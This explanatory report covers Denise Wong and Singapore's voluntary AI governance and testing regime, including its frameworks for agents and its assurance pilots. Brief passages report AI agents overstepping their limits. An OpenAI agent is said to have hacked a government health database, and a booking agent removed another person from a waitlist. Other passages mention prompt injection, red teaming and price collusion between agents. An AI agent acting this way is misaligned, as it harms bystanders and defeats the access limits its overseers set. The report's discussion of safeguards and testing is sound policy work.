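# Denise Wong and Singapore's approach to governing and testing AI

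## Who is Denise Wong, and what does she say AI governance is for?

Denise Wong oversees Singapore's policy on AI governance, meaning the laws, guidance and checks that shape how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. She works at the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that promotes and regulates the digital economy, and since April 2026 she has also headed the country's privacy regulator. Singapore relies on voluntary guidance for companies, tools for testing AI systems, and narrow laws against specific harms, such as deepfakes of election candidates. It has no general AI law like the one the European Union adopted in 2024. Wong helps design this approach and often explains it in public, mostly to people who work in privacy and data protection.

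### Her posts in late 2026

Wong's main job is Assistant Chief Executive at IMDA, where she is responsible for the Data Innovation and Protection Group and for AI governance policy. She is also Commissioner of the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), which enforces Singapore's data protection law, and she oversees all of its regulatory and enforcement decisions. She became Commissioner on 1 April 2026, according to the PDPC's *Ms Denise Wong Appointed as Commissioner of Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Commission* (2026). Older biographies list her as Deputy Commissioner, the post she had held since July 2023.

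Wong held two other posts in early 2026 and may still hold them. ATxSG's *Denise Wong*, a speaker profile for a technology conference held in Singapore in May 2026, lists her as Co-Director of the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Co-Chair of the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative that promotes the OECD's principles for trustworthy AI. But the profile still gives her title as Deputy Commissioner, so its text must date from before April, and the PDPC's announcement of her promotion mentions neither role. IAPP's *Denise Wong, AIGP*, a profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, lists her as a member of the expert panel that advises what is now the International AI Safety Report.

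### How the bodies fit together

IMDA reports to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI), which is led by the minister Josephine Teo. Wong told Roy Choudhury (2024), in *Denise Wong, Assistant Chief Executive and Deputy Commissioner of PDPC*, that she oversees data and AI governance policy "working closely with" the ministry. Teo speaks for the government and Wong for the agency, so a remark by one is not evidence of the other's views.

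The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, brings companies together to develop AI testing tools and practices. It is named after AI Verify, IMDA's framework and software toolkit for testing AI systems against 11 governance principles. Wong described the Foundation to Foo (2025), in *PDPC’s Denise Wong on Building Trust in Singapore’s Data and AI Future*, as a consortium of over 200 companies from which officials gather feedback. Shameek Kundu runs the Foundation as executive director, and Wong is connected to it through IMDA. IMDA and the Foundation also publish guidance together, including the 2024 model framework for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images).

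According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page, the government gave the role of Safety Institute to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, which works with IMDA on evaluating AI systems and on gaps in the science of AI safety. Its executive director in 2025 was Lam Kwok Yan, a computing professor at Nanyang Technological University, according to SCAI's *Kwok Yan LAM* (2025). Wong, as co-director, therefore did not lead the institute alone. The conference profile says that she oversaw its priority work on policy, engineering and research together with the centre.

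Much of these bodies' work is testing and assurance. Technical testing means running an AI system on chosen inputs and measuring what it does. This differs from reviewing a company's procedures, because the paperwork can be in order while the product makes mistakes. Assurance is evidence, often from an outside tester, that lets other people trust a system to meet stated expectations. For example, the developer of software that summarises patients' records can test it by feeding it records and counting the errors. A clinic that wants to buy the software has assurance once someone it trusts has counted the errors and shown it the results.

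### A regulator before she was an AI official

Wong's career suggests that she is not against binding rules. Before her current job, she led a team that brought in legislative amendments against online harms on social media, and then set up the Online Communications Office, which regulates the platforms, according to SCAI's *Denise WONG* (2025). She also oversaw teams that regulate against online misinformation and telecom scams.

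She still uses the social media work as a model. On a panel at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth* (2026), she explained that a broad statute creates the legal framework and codes of practice under it contain the details. Officials can revise a code far more easily than Parliament can revise an Act.

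Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) is structured similarly, she said. The Act sets broad outcomes, and the PDPC fills in the detail through advisory guidelines. The guidelines are called advisory, but Wong (2024), in *Balancing Act*, described them as the commission's interpretation of the law, "so they are for compliance". A company that ignores them risks breaking the Act, whereas ignoring a model framework for AI breaks no law, because the frameworks have no such Act behind them. Newcomers can easily confuse the two kinds of document because the same official is responsible for both.

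This method has a mixed record on speed. In July 2024 Wong said that the PDPC was looking at how generative AI uses personal data. A year later she told Foo that the work was still going on with industry behind closed doors. Koek and Curatella (2026) report in *FPF at the Singapore Data Festival 2026*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, that the final guidelines came out on 20 July 2026. The guidelines confirm that the law's exception for publicly available data covers scraping the web. They also say that a company asking for people's consent to train AI models must state that purpose explicitly, instead of mentioning "new product development". These clarifications are useful, but two years is a long wait for guidelines, whose main attraction is speed. IMDA moved faster on its framework for AI agents, which it launched in January 2026 and had updated by May.

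### Guardrails, trust and adoption

Wong's general position has barely changed since 2024. In *Balancing Act* she said that guardrails against the key risks create "a trusted ecosystem to enable maximum innovation". In 2025 she told Foo that the philosophy had always been "just the right amount of guardrails for maximal innovation". She reasons that companies will build more freely if they know what good practice looks like, and that people will use what those companies build if they feel protected. The technology benefits the public only once this happens, and she calls the public good her "North Star". She also discussed topics including emerging risks, the need for governance and AI for the public good in a 2024 podcast with the consultancy Analysys Mason.

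At the February 2026 panel, Wong gave her clearest account of where law fits in. She said that trust and safety are the outcome, governance is the framework for achieving them, and regulation is one mechanism within that framework. A government uses regulation "when the necessary and correct conditions exist", and her main condition is a clear harm. She gave three examples where Singapore had legislated: deepfakes of candidates during an election period, online harms that involve AI, and scams. She would leave many other problems to existing rules for particular sectors or existing law such as the PDPA.

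For the remaining questions, which apply to every sector, such as how open a company should be about its AI systems and how it should organise their oversight, Singapore publishes principles. "We haven't seen the need to regulate that horizontal layer just yet," Wong said, and "just yet" leaves open the possibility of regulating it later. In the meantime, she wants a market for assurance, in which some firms want their systems checked, others sell the checking, and both use "proto-standards" to judge what a good result looks like.

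She also gave a reason to wait before writing detailed laws. Countries differ in what they count as harmful, and a shared list of AI harms is only beginning to form, so a detailed law written now would fix in place a list that is still changing.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, said on the same panel that American law already forbids discrimination in hiring but is hard to enforce when software screens applicants. Applicants who are screened out hear nothing back and cannot see why, and those who sue will struggle to prove their case. Givens therefore argued for duties to disclose and assess AI systems in high-stakes settings, so that existing laws can work.

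This is awkward for a policy of legislating once a harm is clear, because some harms will stay unclear as long as nobody has to disclose anything. The hiring case therefore seems closer to an objection to Wong's approach than an example of it, although the moderator, Trevor Hughes, treated it as an example of a clear harm that might justify more law. Wong had said that Singapore handles transparency through principles, and she did not address the point before the discussion moved on.

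### From balance to "hand in hand"

Wong's language, at least, has changed since 2024, when she spoke of balance. In *Balancing Act*, she said that Singapore lets companies use personal data and requires that they do it safely, and she told Roy Choudhury that her work balanced economic opportunity with public safety and trust. In July 2026, Galvez (2026), in *Singapore's AI ambitions are reshaping role of its privacy regulator*, asked her about privacy and AI. "I don't really see it as needing to balance," she said. "They come hand in hand." Later that month, in DPEX Network's *PDPC Commissioner Denise Wong on Governing Agentic AI, PETs* (2026), she used seatbelts as an analogy, saying that if engineers design with the passenger in mind, everything else can move at speed. She also argued that companies that build in trust from the start cope better when the rules change.

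Galvez thinks the underlying policy is the same and only the context is new. That is probably right, but the two ways of talking differ in meaning. Someone who speaks of balance admits that protection sometimes requires giving something up. The seatbelt comparison works best when the person at risk is also the customer, who can take their business elsewhere. It works less well for bystanders. Koek and Curatella describe a discussion of smart glasses and similar devices at which speakers noted that Singapore's exceptions for publicly available data and for personal or domestic use may leave the people around the wearer with little recourse. The maker of the glasses loses no sale by ignoring those people. When DPEX Network asked Wong about AI wearables at work, she replied that the PDPA's existing principles, such as consent and purpose limitation, still apply, and that how they apply is partly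 a question for society.

Wong also offers no figures to show that guardrails raise adoption. That link is a plausible working assumption, and everyone else on the February panel, including the Microsoft representative, shared some version of it.

Where Wong is most concrete is on engineering. The PDPC runs a sandbox, a supervised trial, for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations draw on data while protecting the people it describes. Companies bring a design to the commission before launch, and its staff go through the architecture as well as the law. "Maybe you need to add a salt to your hash," she told Galvez by way of example. (A hash is a scrambled stand-in for a piece of data such as a phone number. A salt is random text mixed in beforehand, so that nobody can recover the number by scrambling every possible one and comparing.)

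When the February panel was asked for one promising idea in trust and safety, she chose these technologies over any legal reform. She recalled that two years earlier nobody could work out how to train AI models by federated learning, in which each organisation keeps its own data and shares only what the model learns from it. Now she thought companies were doing it in production. She said that, as a lawyer, she was allowed to say that "sometimes the law cannot solve the problem." However, Galvez points out that many privacy regulators would struggle to find staff who can hold this kind of conversation.

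In her best-known remark about human judgement, Wong told Roy Choudhury that AI in government "isn't about replacing human judgment but augmenting it". She was answering a question about the public sector, not setting out a general theory of how people and machines should divide their work.

### What she has said about agents and severe risks

An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions, such as changing a database or making a payment, with limited human direction. In 2024, Wong said agents were the technology she most wanted to explore the following year, and that people had to learn to deploy them "widely, and responsibly". She discussed them in most detail in the July 2026 interview with DPEX Network, where she said that earlier chatbots mainly answered questions, whereas agents make decisions and act for their users. She expects agents to bring large gains in productivity and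 accessibility, but worries about how to assess their risks, limit them, and explain them to users.

She treats accountability as the core of the problem. If a company's AI purchasing agent orders ten times too much stock, the loss might fall on the company, the firm that built the agent, or the developer of the model inside it. Wong said that officials had gathered legal experts to consider whether existing private law, which settles disputes between people and companies, can deal with such cases. She said the discussion paper that followed "raised a lot of questions", and she did not claim to have the answers. On a panel of regulators in July 2026, she described Singapore's wider approach, which Koek and Curatella paraphrase as binding data protection law paired with guidance that officials keep revising as companies report back.

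There is little on record about Wong's views on the most severe risks. In February she said that the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of what advanced AI can do and how it might go wrong, was starting to provide a basis for shared categories of harm, but she did not say which of them worry her. In May 2026 she moderated the panel in ATxSG's *Building AI's Guardrails*, whose speakers included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist known for his warnings about losing control of AI, but her job as moderator was to draw out other people's views.

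Wong does not discuss the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI systems in her interviews with Roy Choudhury, Foo, Galvez and DPEX Network. This doesn't mean she thinks it unlikely, since her interviewers mostly write for privacy officers and civil servants, and none of them asked about it. She comes closest when she talks about limiting what agents can do and keeping humans accountable for them, but there she has in mind a business whose software oversteps its instructions, which is a much smaller problem than a system nobody can stop.

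## What do Singapore's frameworks ask of companies, and why are they voluntary?

Singapore has published three model frameworks, all of them voluntary for companies. The first, from 2019 with a second edition in 2020, covers good practice for traditional AI, meaning models that make predictions from historical data. The second (2024) covers generative AI, and the third (2026) covers AI agents.

### The 2024 framework for generative AI

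The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) has nine dimensions:

- accountability: who answers to users when several companies are behind a product
- data: the quality of training data, and the use of personal and copyrighted material
- trusted development and deployment: good safety practice, with disclosures like the label on a food packet
- incident reporting
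- testing and assurance by third parties
- security: new kinds of attack on the model itself
- content provenance: technical marks that show where a piece of content came from
- safety and alignment research
- AI for the public good: wider access, use in government, and training for workers

Much of this is work for governments and researchers. The research dimension, for example, mentions "future catastrophic risks" mainly as a reason to fund more science. Wong does not discuss these risks in her interviews. She told Foo that this was one of the "broader, higher-level frameworks", with more practical documents, such as IMDA's testing starter kit, under it.

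When a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, it is hard to hold anyone accountable, because the chatbot may combine one firm's model with another's servers and a third's app, and each firm can blame the others. IMDA and the Foundation suggest dividing responsibility beforehand, according to how much each firm controls. They borrow the idea from cloud computing, where providers and customers have written lists of who secures what. A firm that builds on a model anyone can download is responsible for more. For instance, it should get the model from a reputable site to reduce the risk that someone has tampered with it.

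Some harms will fall outside any such list. For these, the framework's suggestions include indemnities, more flexible liability law, and no-fault insurance, which pays out regardless of who is to blame. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others already offered indemnities against copyright claims in 2024. IMDA and the Foundation recommend only that people consider these ideas, so the framework gives users who suffer a loss no new rights.

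Under the framework's guidance on incident reporting, developers should give outside researchers a way to report weaknesses before they cause an incident, and should fix each weakness before making it public. Software companies typically allow 90 days for the fix. After an incident, a company needs an internal process for alerting the right people, who may include the public and the government if the damage is serious and AI played a large part in it. The framework doesn't define a "severe AI incident" or set a deadline for reporting one, but it refers to the EU's AI Act, under which providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents within 15 days.

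For testing and assurance, IMDA and the Foundation want outsiders to check AI systems much as auditors check accounts. This requires common methods, so that people can compare results, and independent testers, who might eventually be formally accredited. Both were undeveloped in 2024. IMDA and the Foundation expected outside testers to begin with the same benchmarks (standard sets of questions) that developers use. They conceded that benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, "still fall far short" of a robust assessment. This is one of the better arguments against binding rules at that stage, since legally requiring companies to pass a test does little good if the test is unreliable.

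### The 2026 framework for agents

The framework for agents is narrower and much more practical. Josephine Teo launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), it is for organisations that want to deploy agents, whether they build or buy them.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent's action-space as what its tools and permissions allow it to do, and its autonomy as how far it can decide for itself how to reach a goal. An agent that can edit any file but needs approval at every step has a wide action-space and little autonomy.

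The framework has four dimensions. To see how they fit together, suppose a retailer wants an agent to fix bugs in the software behind its online shop.

The retailer first assesses and limits the risks. IMDA's risk factors include whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. An edit to a test copy of the code is easy to reverse, but releasing that edit to the live shop might charge customers twice, which is harder to put right. So the retailer lets the agent edit the copy but withholds the passwords to the live system and the customer database. It also gives the agent its own identity, tied to a named engineer, with no more access than that engineer has. IMDA prefers such limits to instructions in a prompt, which an agent may fail to follow.

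Dayos, an automation company, set similar limits on its IT support agent. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It is barred from handling the remaining 10%, which include releasing software to live systems.

The retailer must then make humans meaningfully accountable. Managers decide which jobs the agent may do, product and security teams each have their own duties, and the contract with any supplier should set out who is responsible for what. The retailer also decides when the agent must stop and ask for approval, especially before doing anything costly or irreversible. For example, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files freely by default but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires when the session ends. When CodeBuddy proposes a complicated command, it explains the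 command in plain language so that the engineer knows what they are approving.

People who are repeatedly asked to approve an agent's actions tend to stop reading the requests. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, reduced the number of approvals its developers had to give by letting agents run some commands without asking, inside a sealed-off part of the computer.

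Technical controls are the third dimension. Before release, the retailer tests whether the agent finishes the job, follows company policy, uses the right tools and handles errors. It repeats the tests because an agent can behave differently each time it does the same task. It then introduces the agent gradually, keeps logs that nobody can delete, and sets an alert that halts the agent if, say, it tries to access the customer database. GovTech took these steps with real coding agents. In October 2025 it gave two to its own staff, for lower-risk systems only, and blocked connections to outside tools. By May 2026 it was starting to extend them to developers in other agencies.

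Finally, the retailer has to help its engineers use the agent responsibly by telling them what it can do, how it tends to fail, and whom to contact when it does. IMDA is also concerned that if the agent makes all the simple fixes, junior engineers may never learn to make them, and nobody will be able to take over when the agent breaks down. If an agent deals with customers, the company should tell them at the start that it is an agent.

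Some companies depend less on people approving each step. Terminal 3, a data privacy firm in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that limits which records the agent may use and how much it may pay out, and secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, so an attacker cannot trick it into revealing them. This looks more reliable than depending on an engineer who may be tired, but it suits payroll better than bug-fixing, where it is harder to list every permitted action in advance. The evidence is thin because the companies supplied the cases themselves and some sell the products in question. Tencent, GovTech and Terminal 3 give no figures for how often their controls fail.

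### What changed in May 2026

IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it again on 5 June. The four dimensions stayed the same, but one substantial addition covers systems in which several agents interact. For example, a customer service agent might offer refunds to settle complaints quickly while another agent, assigned to protect revenue, blocks them. Pricing agents at rival firms might watch each other's prices and settle on high ones without being told to collude. IMDA notes that researchers are still studying how far these risks differ in kind from those of a single agent.

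IMDA also added advice to track how often human reviewers overrule an agent and how long they take to decide, since a very low rate or a very short time may mean that they have stopped checking. Other new advice covers choosing between built-in limits and prompts, and reviewing small changes that might have large effects in a complex system.

Many of the new pages are case studies, including one on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that launched with limited security controls. A statute would rarely address a single product, but IMDA advises companies to keep OpenClaw away from critical systems and off work devices that hold sensitive data.

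### The case for voluntary guidance, and the objection

Officials can revise guidance within months, which is a large part of the case for it. A law that copied the January framework would have left out the new section on risks from several agents.

Foo asked Wong in July 2025 whether Singapore might move towards more prescriptive rules for some high-risk uses of AI, like those in the EU's AI Act. Wong replied that frameworks and testing were the "initial building blocks" for reaching "a consensus on what good looks like". Meanwhile, she said, the government would legislate against "the worst of harms or pressing concerns". She cited Singapore's 2024 law against deepfakes of election candidates. She did not rule out broader rules later.

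This order makes sense while nobody is sure which safeguards work, but guidance has no effect on a company that never reads it. Lee Gang is the chief executive of ELGO AI, which develops and hosts AI systems. In IMDA's article *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World*, last updated in March 2026, he says that most providers "just develop and launch" and that "maybe one out of ten even asks how to evaluate properly".

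Lee's figure is a guess, and his company has worked on a project with IMDA's testing tools, so he may benefit from more demand for evaluation. But IMDA similarly concludes in the article that AI safety cannot rely on individual providers "doing the right thing voluntarily".

IMDA's remedy is to make testing easier and more credible while keeping it voluntary. This may work where customers ask for proof. Lee says his clients want to know why they should believe a safety evaluation, and that the names of AI Verify and IMDA reassure them. It will do less where customers don't ask, or where the people at risk aren't customers. The companies that IMDA thanks for their help with the agentic framework include Google, Microsoft and the bank OCBC, which are probably more careful than most, so their willingness to take part is weak evidence about the other nine in ten providers.

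### The questions in Parliament

Members of Parliament returned to this problem several times in 2026. On 25 February, Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks on high-risk AI tools, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok. He also asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with the model framework. MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing", and that it would update its policies as they matured. It pointed to Singapore's online safety codes and a forthcoming online safety Act, but did not mention audits.

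On 6 May, the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn the voluntary framework for agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) did not name a trigger. It said uses and safeguards were still evolving and that it would keep watching them with sector regulators. It also said organisations should not let agents take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, though the framework has no penalty for doing so.

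MDDI (2026) gave the fullest answer on 7 July, when Alex Yeo asked which risk thresholds would justify regulation and whether the ministry would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, such as those about jobs. The ministry said the need for regulation depends on how people deploy the technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. It argued that existing laws already cover many of the risks. Employers who use AI will have to comply with the Workplace Fairness Act, which was not yet in force, and the police can use the Online Criminal Harms Act against AI-enabled scams. The ministry said the government will act where existing measures fall short and officials can design a suitable response, as it did on election deepfakes.

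The ministry gave Yeo some considerations but no thresholds, and it did not directly answer his question about human oversight. In 2024, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation had said that policymakers could set risk thresholds above which advanced models would face extra oversight. Hiring is also an awkward example of a problem that existing law can handle. As Alexandra Reeve Givens said on the February panel, rejected applicants often cannot find out why they were rejected.

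In the July reply, MDDI said that guidelines for particular sectors "may not be for compliance at the outset", but give regulators useful feedback for future policies. On this view, voluntary guidance is partly a trial run for regulation, which fits Wong's remark in February that Singapore had not needed to regulate this layer "just yet".

Cai tried again on 5 August, asking how careful the law expects companies that deploy agents to be (the standard of care) and whether high-consequence uses would face mandatory requirements. MDDI (2026) restated the framework's principles and referred him to the July reply, but did not specify a legal standard.

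By October the questions were more urgent, because an OpenAI agent had hacked into a national healthcare database in Australia. This was the first known case of AI hacking a government network, according to Elysia Tan (2026), in *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*. Teo told Parliament that no agency in Singapore had received a report of an unsupervised AI agent attacking its systems. On 7 October Tan Kiat How, the Senior Minister of State at MDDI, said that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents, but the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks and systems" to account for agents' greater autonomy. His wording leaves room for either stricter guidance or legislation.

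### The financial regulator goes further

On the same day, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. MAS had published a draft in November 2025 and taken comments until the end of January, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025).

The guidelines apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports the main expectations, which are that institutions make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, control the risks from other companies' AI, and match their effort to the level of risk. Boards and senior managers are responsible for oversight. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable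 for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a bank remains accountable for AI that a supplier develops or runs for it. The 2024 framework had left industry to work out how to divide responsibility between the two.

Institutions have until 7 October 2027 to meet the requirements on oversight and risk management systems, and another year to meet those on life cycle controls and staff capability, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Benicia Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS will consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for AI agents.

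MAS had already published a white paper on AI agents in July 2026, written with financial institutions and technology firms, which Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes. MAS and its partners propose checkpoints that verify and record each action an agent wants to take, such as a payment, before it happens. MAS said these are needed because agents increasingly work too fast for people to oversee them in practice. This is in some tension with IMDA's framework, which gives payments as an example of an irreversible action that may need human approval. A company can partly reconcile the two by requiring approval only for payments above a certain amount, as IMDA suggests.

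### Which of these bind anyone?

The statutes that bind companies include the election deepfake law, the Online Criminal Harms Act, the Personal Data Protection Act and, once it is in force, the Workplace Fairness Act. Each deals with a particular harm or with personal data, and none creates a general duty to test AI before using it.

The MAS guidelines are not law, but banks have a reason to follow them. Breaching one is not an offence in itself, but MAS can take into account how well a firm has followed the guidelines when it judges how risky the firm is.

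The model frameworks and the white paper on financial agents bind nobody by themselves, but a customer can write parts of a framework into a contract. A court deciding whether a company was careless might also consider what IMDA recommended, although MDDI did not address that question when Cai raised it. Currently, the retailer could give its agent the passwords to the live shop and skip the tests without breaking any AI-specific rule, and no regulator could use the framework to require the tests beforehand. If the agent then leaked customers' details, the PDPC could investigate, and if it charged people twice, they could demand refunds.

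## How does Singapore test AI systems, and what has the testing shown?

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation publish free testing tools and pair companies with outside firms that test their AI products. So far this work has revealed more about how to test AI than about how safe the products are, because the companies keep most of the results confidential.

### AI Verify and Project Moonshot

IMDA released AI Verify for an international pilot in May 2022 and made its code public in 2023, according to IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Singapore*. AI Verify's 11 principles are transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being.

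Software can measure only some of these. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. To test fairness, the bank runs the model on the records of past applicants and compares its error rates for men and women. It can also test robustness by altering the records slightly and checking whether the decisions change. To test explainability, it works out which details influenced the decisions most. Accountability is harder to measure, so the bank completes a checklist about its procedures and supports its answers with documents, such as a record of who approved the model. The toolkit combines the test results and the checklist in a report, which the bank can show to its board or its customers. IMDA does not offer the report as a guarantee that the system is safe.

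IMDA designed the original technical tests for traditional AI like the loan model, whose outputs are numbers or categories that a tester can mark right or wrong. These tests could not test generative AI, because a summary can be good or bad in many ways and a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. IMDA has since extended the AI Verify framework to generative AI. The Foundation built a separate open-source toolkit, Project Moonshot, for testing large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and the applications that companies build on them.

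Moonshot offers both benchmarks and red teaming. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) compares a benchmark to an exam. The evaluator that marks the answers can be a simple rule, a person or another language model. A red teamer adapts to the application's replies, perhaps over a long conversation, and so can find weaknesses that nobody thought to test for in the benchmark.

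Wong told Foo that after the 2024 framework, the question was what it meant "in terms of actually testing AI systems". She said of Moonshot, "It's not perfect, but it's a reference for developers". The Foundation's next project showed how much developers still have to work out alone.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and the Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. They came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. About half were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, such as Taiwan, Germany and the United States.

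The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists five ground rules:

- The application had to use at least one language model, or a similar model that also handles images or sound.
- It had to be live or intended for release.
- The exercise had to consist of technical testing, as opposed to a review of procedures.
- The testers had to test the whole application, as well as or instead of the model inside it.
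- The testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it.

Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, although seven of these were trial versions or open only to a limited group. People had therefore started using most of the applications before this round of outside testing.

The Foundation gives two reasons for testing applications. The first is that context affects how much harm an error does. An invented fact does more damage in a hospital than on an employee helpdesk. The second is that applications are complex. They connect a model to a company's own documents and software, and any of these can fail. For example, a shop's chatbot might retrieve last year's refund policy and summarise it correctly, an error that a test of the model alone would not catch.

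Each organisation chose the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccuracy was the most common concern, followed by harmful content and breaches of rules specific to the use, such as those on investment advice. Other concerns varied widely. Fourtitude, which provides a customer service chatbot in Malaysia, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. Changi Airport's testers measured how often its chatbot refused questions it should have answered. MIND Interview sells software that screens job candidates, so its testers compared outcomes by sex and race.

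This variety made off-the-shelf tests much less useful. Testers used standard benchmarks in only five of the 17 cases, mostly for general risks such as toxic content, because no public benchmark has questions about a particular company's internal documents. Thirteen participants had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. IMDA said in *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025) that risks often depend on the industry, culture, language and organisation, and recommended involving subject experts throughout.

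Those experts turned out to be hard to replace. They narrowed down the risks, wrote the correct answers, and decided what to do about the results. Most testers used a language model to mark the application's answers, since people cannot read thousands of them, but experts still had to check the marking. Leigh Bates of PwC, one of the testing firms, warned that a marking model from the same family as the application's model might be biased, though PwC had not seen this happen. Shameek Kundu of the Foundation told The Straits Times that the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". The Foundation also found that organisations underestimate how much of their experts' time testing will take.

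### One case, from risk to result

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, used a language model to summarise reports on colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The application also read the laboratory's report on any tissue removed and used American medical guidelines to recommend when to examine the patient again. If it missed a polyp (a growth that may become cancerous) or got its size wrong, the patient might be called back too late.

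The hospital already scored the quality of the summaries automatically, but it was not sure that the score matched a doctor's judgment. General-purpose scores can give every statement in a summary equal weight, but a wrong number of polyps can make the whole summary useless.

SoftServe, a consulting company, therefore built a test around eight key facts, including the number and size of the polyps. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x SoftServe* (2025) describes the steps. Hospital staff and medical experts first established the correct facts and recommendation for about 100 anonymised past reports. The hospital then changed its instructions to the model so that it gave the eight facts in a fixed format that ordinary software could read.

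SoftServe wrote scripts to compare the application's facts and recommendation with the experts'. It also checked for contradictions, such as a summary that reported no adenomas (a common type of polyp) but gave a size for the largest one, and turned the guidelines into code to check whether the recommendation followed from the facts. None of these comparisons needed a language model as judge. The whole exercise took the two teams about 30 hours.

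The accuracy figures are confidential, but the Foundation published some of what the testers learned. In some cases the application got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation, because different findings can lead to the same advice. Someone who checked only the recommendation would have missed the error, and in another patient the same error might have changed the advice. Extracting one fact at a time appeared to be much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. SoftServe's test code also failed to cover some unusual cases.

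SoftServe suggested that the application quote the source text for each fact, so that a doctor could check it quickly, and send uncertain facts to a person. SoftServe also warned that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones. Even if the application had made no mistakes in 100 reports, its true error rate could still have been as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The hospital hoped eventually to use the application without a person checking every summary, which would require a much larger test.

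### The Sandbox and the first starter kit

On 7 July 2025, Josephine Teo announced the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continues the pilot's work. She complained that people would not use a car or a home appliance that nobody had properly tested, yet "AI applications are being used on us without having been properly tested" (Siew, 2025, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*). She hoped companies would help create "soft" standards that could later become formal ones.

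The Sandbox widened the scope of testing to include AI agents, data leaks, and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. According to the AI Verify Foundation's entry criteria (2025), it accepted only applications from which IMDA and the Foundation could learn something new, such as one from an industry that the pilot had missed. This is a sensible way to learn about testing, but it means that the Sandbox does not check every product.

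Fourtitude came back to test a customer service chatbot, this time with a firm called Dynamo AI. They added sensitivities about politics and royalty to the usual list of risks. Their main lesson, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025), was that a company can't "copy-paste" guardrails from one setting to another.

IMDA used the pilot's lessons to write a starter kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. The May 2025 draft covered four risks. Version 1.0, published in January 2026 after more than 60 companies had commented, added bias and now covers five:

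- **Hallucination and inaccuracy:** the application gives wrong or invented answers. Testers also ask questions outside its subject, which it should decline.
- **Bias in decision-making:** it treats some groups unfairly. A tester can change one detail, such as a job applicant's sex, and see if the recommendation changes.
- **Undesirable content:** it produces material that is harmful, illegal or against the company's policies.
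- **Data leakage:** it reveals sensitive information, such as customers' records.
- **Vulnerability to adversarial prompts:** a user, or text hidden in a document, can talk it out of its safeguards.

IMDA recommends checking that an application is still helpful when testing it for undesirable content and data leakage, because a chatbot that refuses every request would pass the other tests.

A company first decides which of these risks matter and what score it will accept. It then tests the application's answers, and after that the application's parts, such as the filter that blocks harmful requests or the search that finds relevant documents. IMDA recommends testing the parts even when the answers look fine, because an application can give a correct answer after retrieving the wrong documents. The hospital had a similar problem, with correct recommendations based on incorrect facts.

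### Testing agents

MDDI said when it launched the agentic framework in January 2026 that IMDA was also working on guidelines for testing agents. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, announced them on 14 October as the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. By then several agents had caused trouble, including the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government system.

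Another of Ng's examples shows why agents need different tests. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that someone in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that only checked whether the agent had secured a place could count this as a success.

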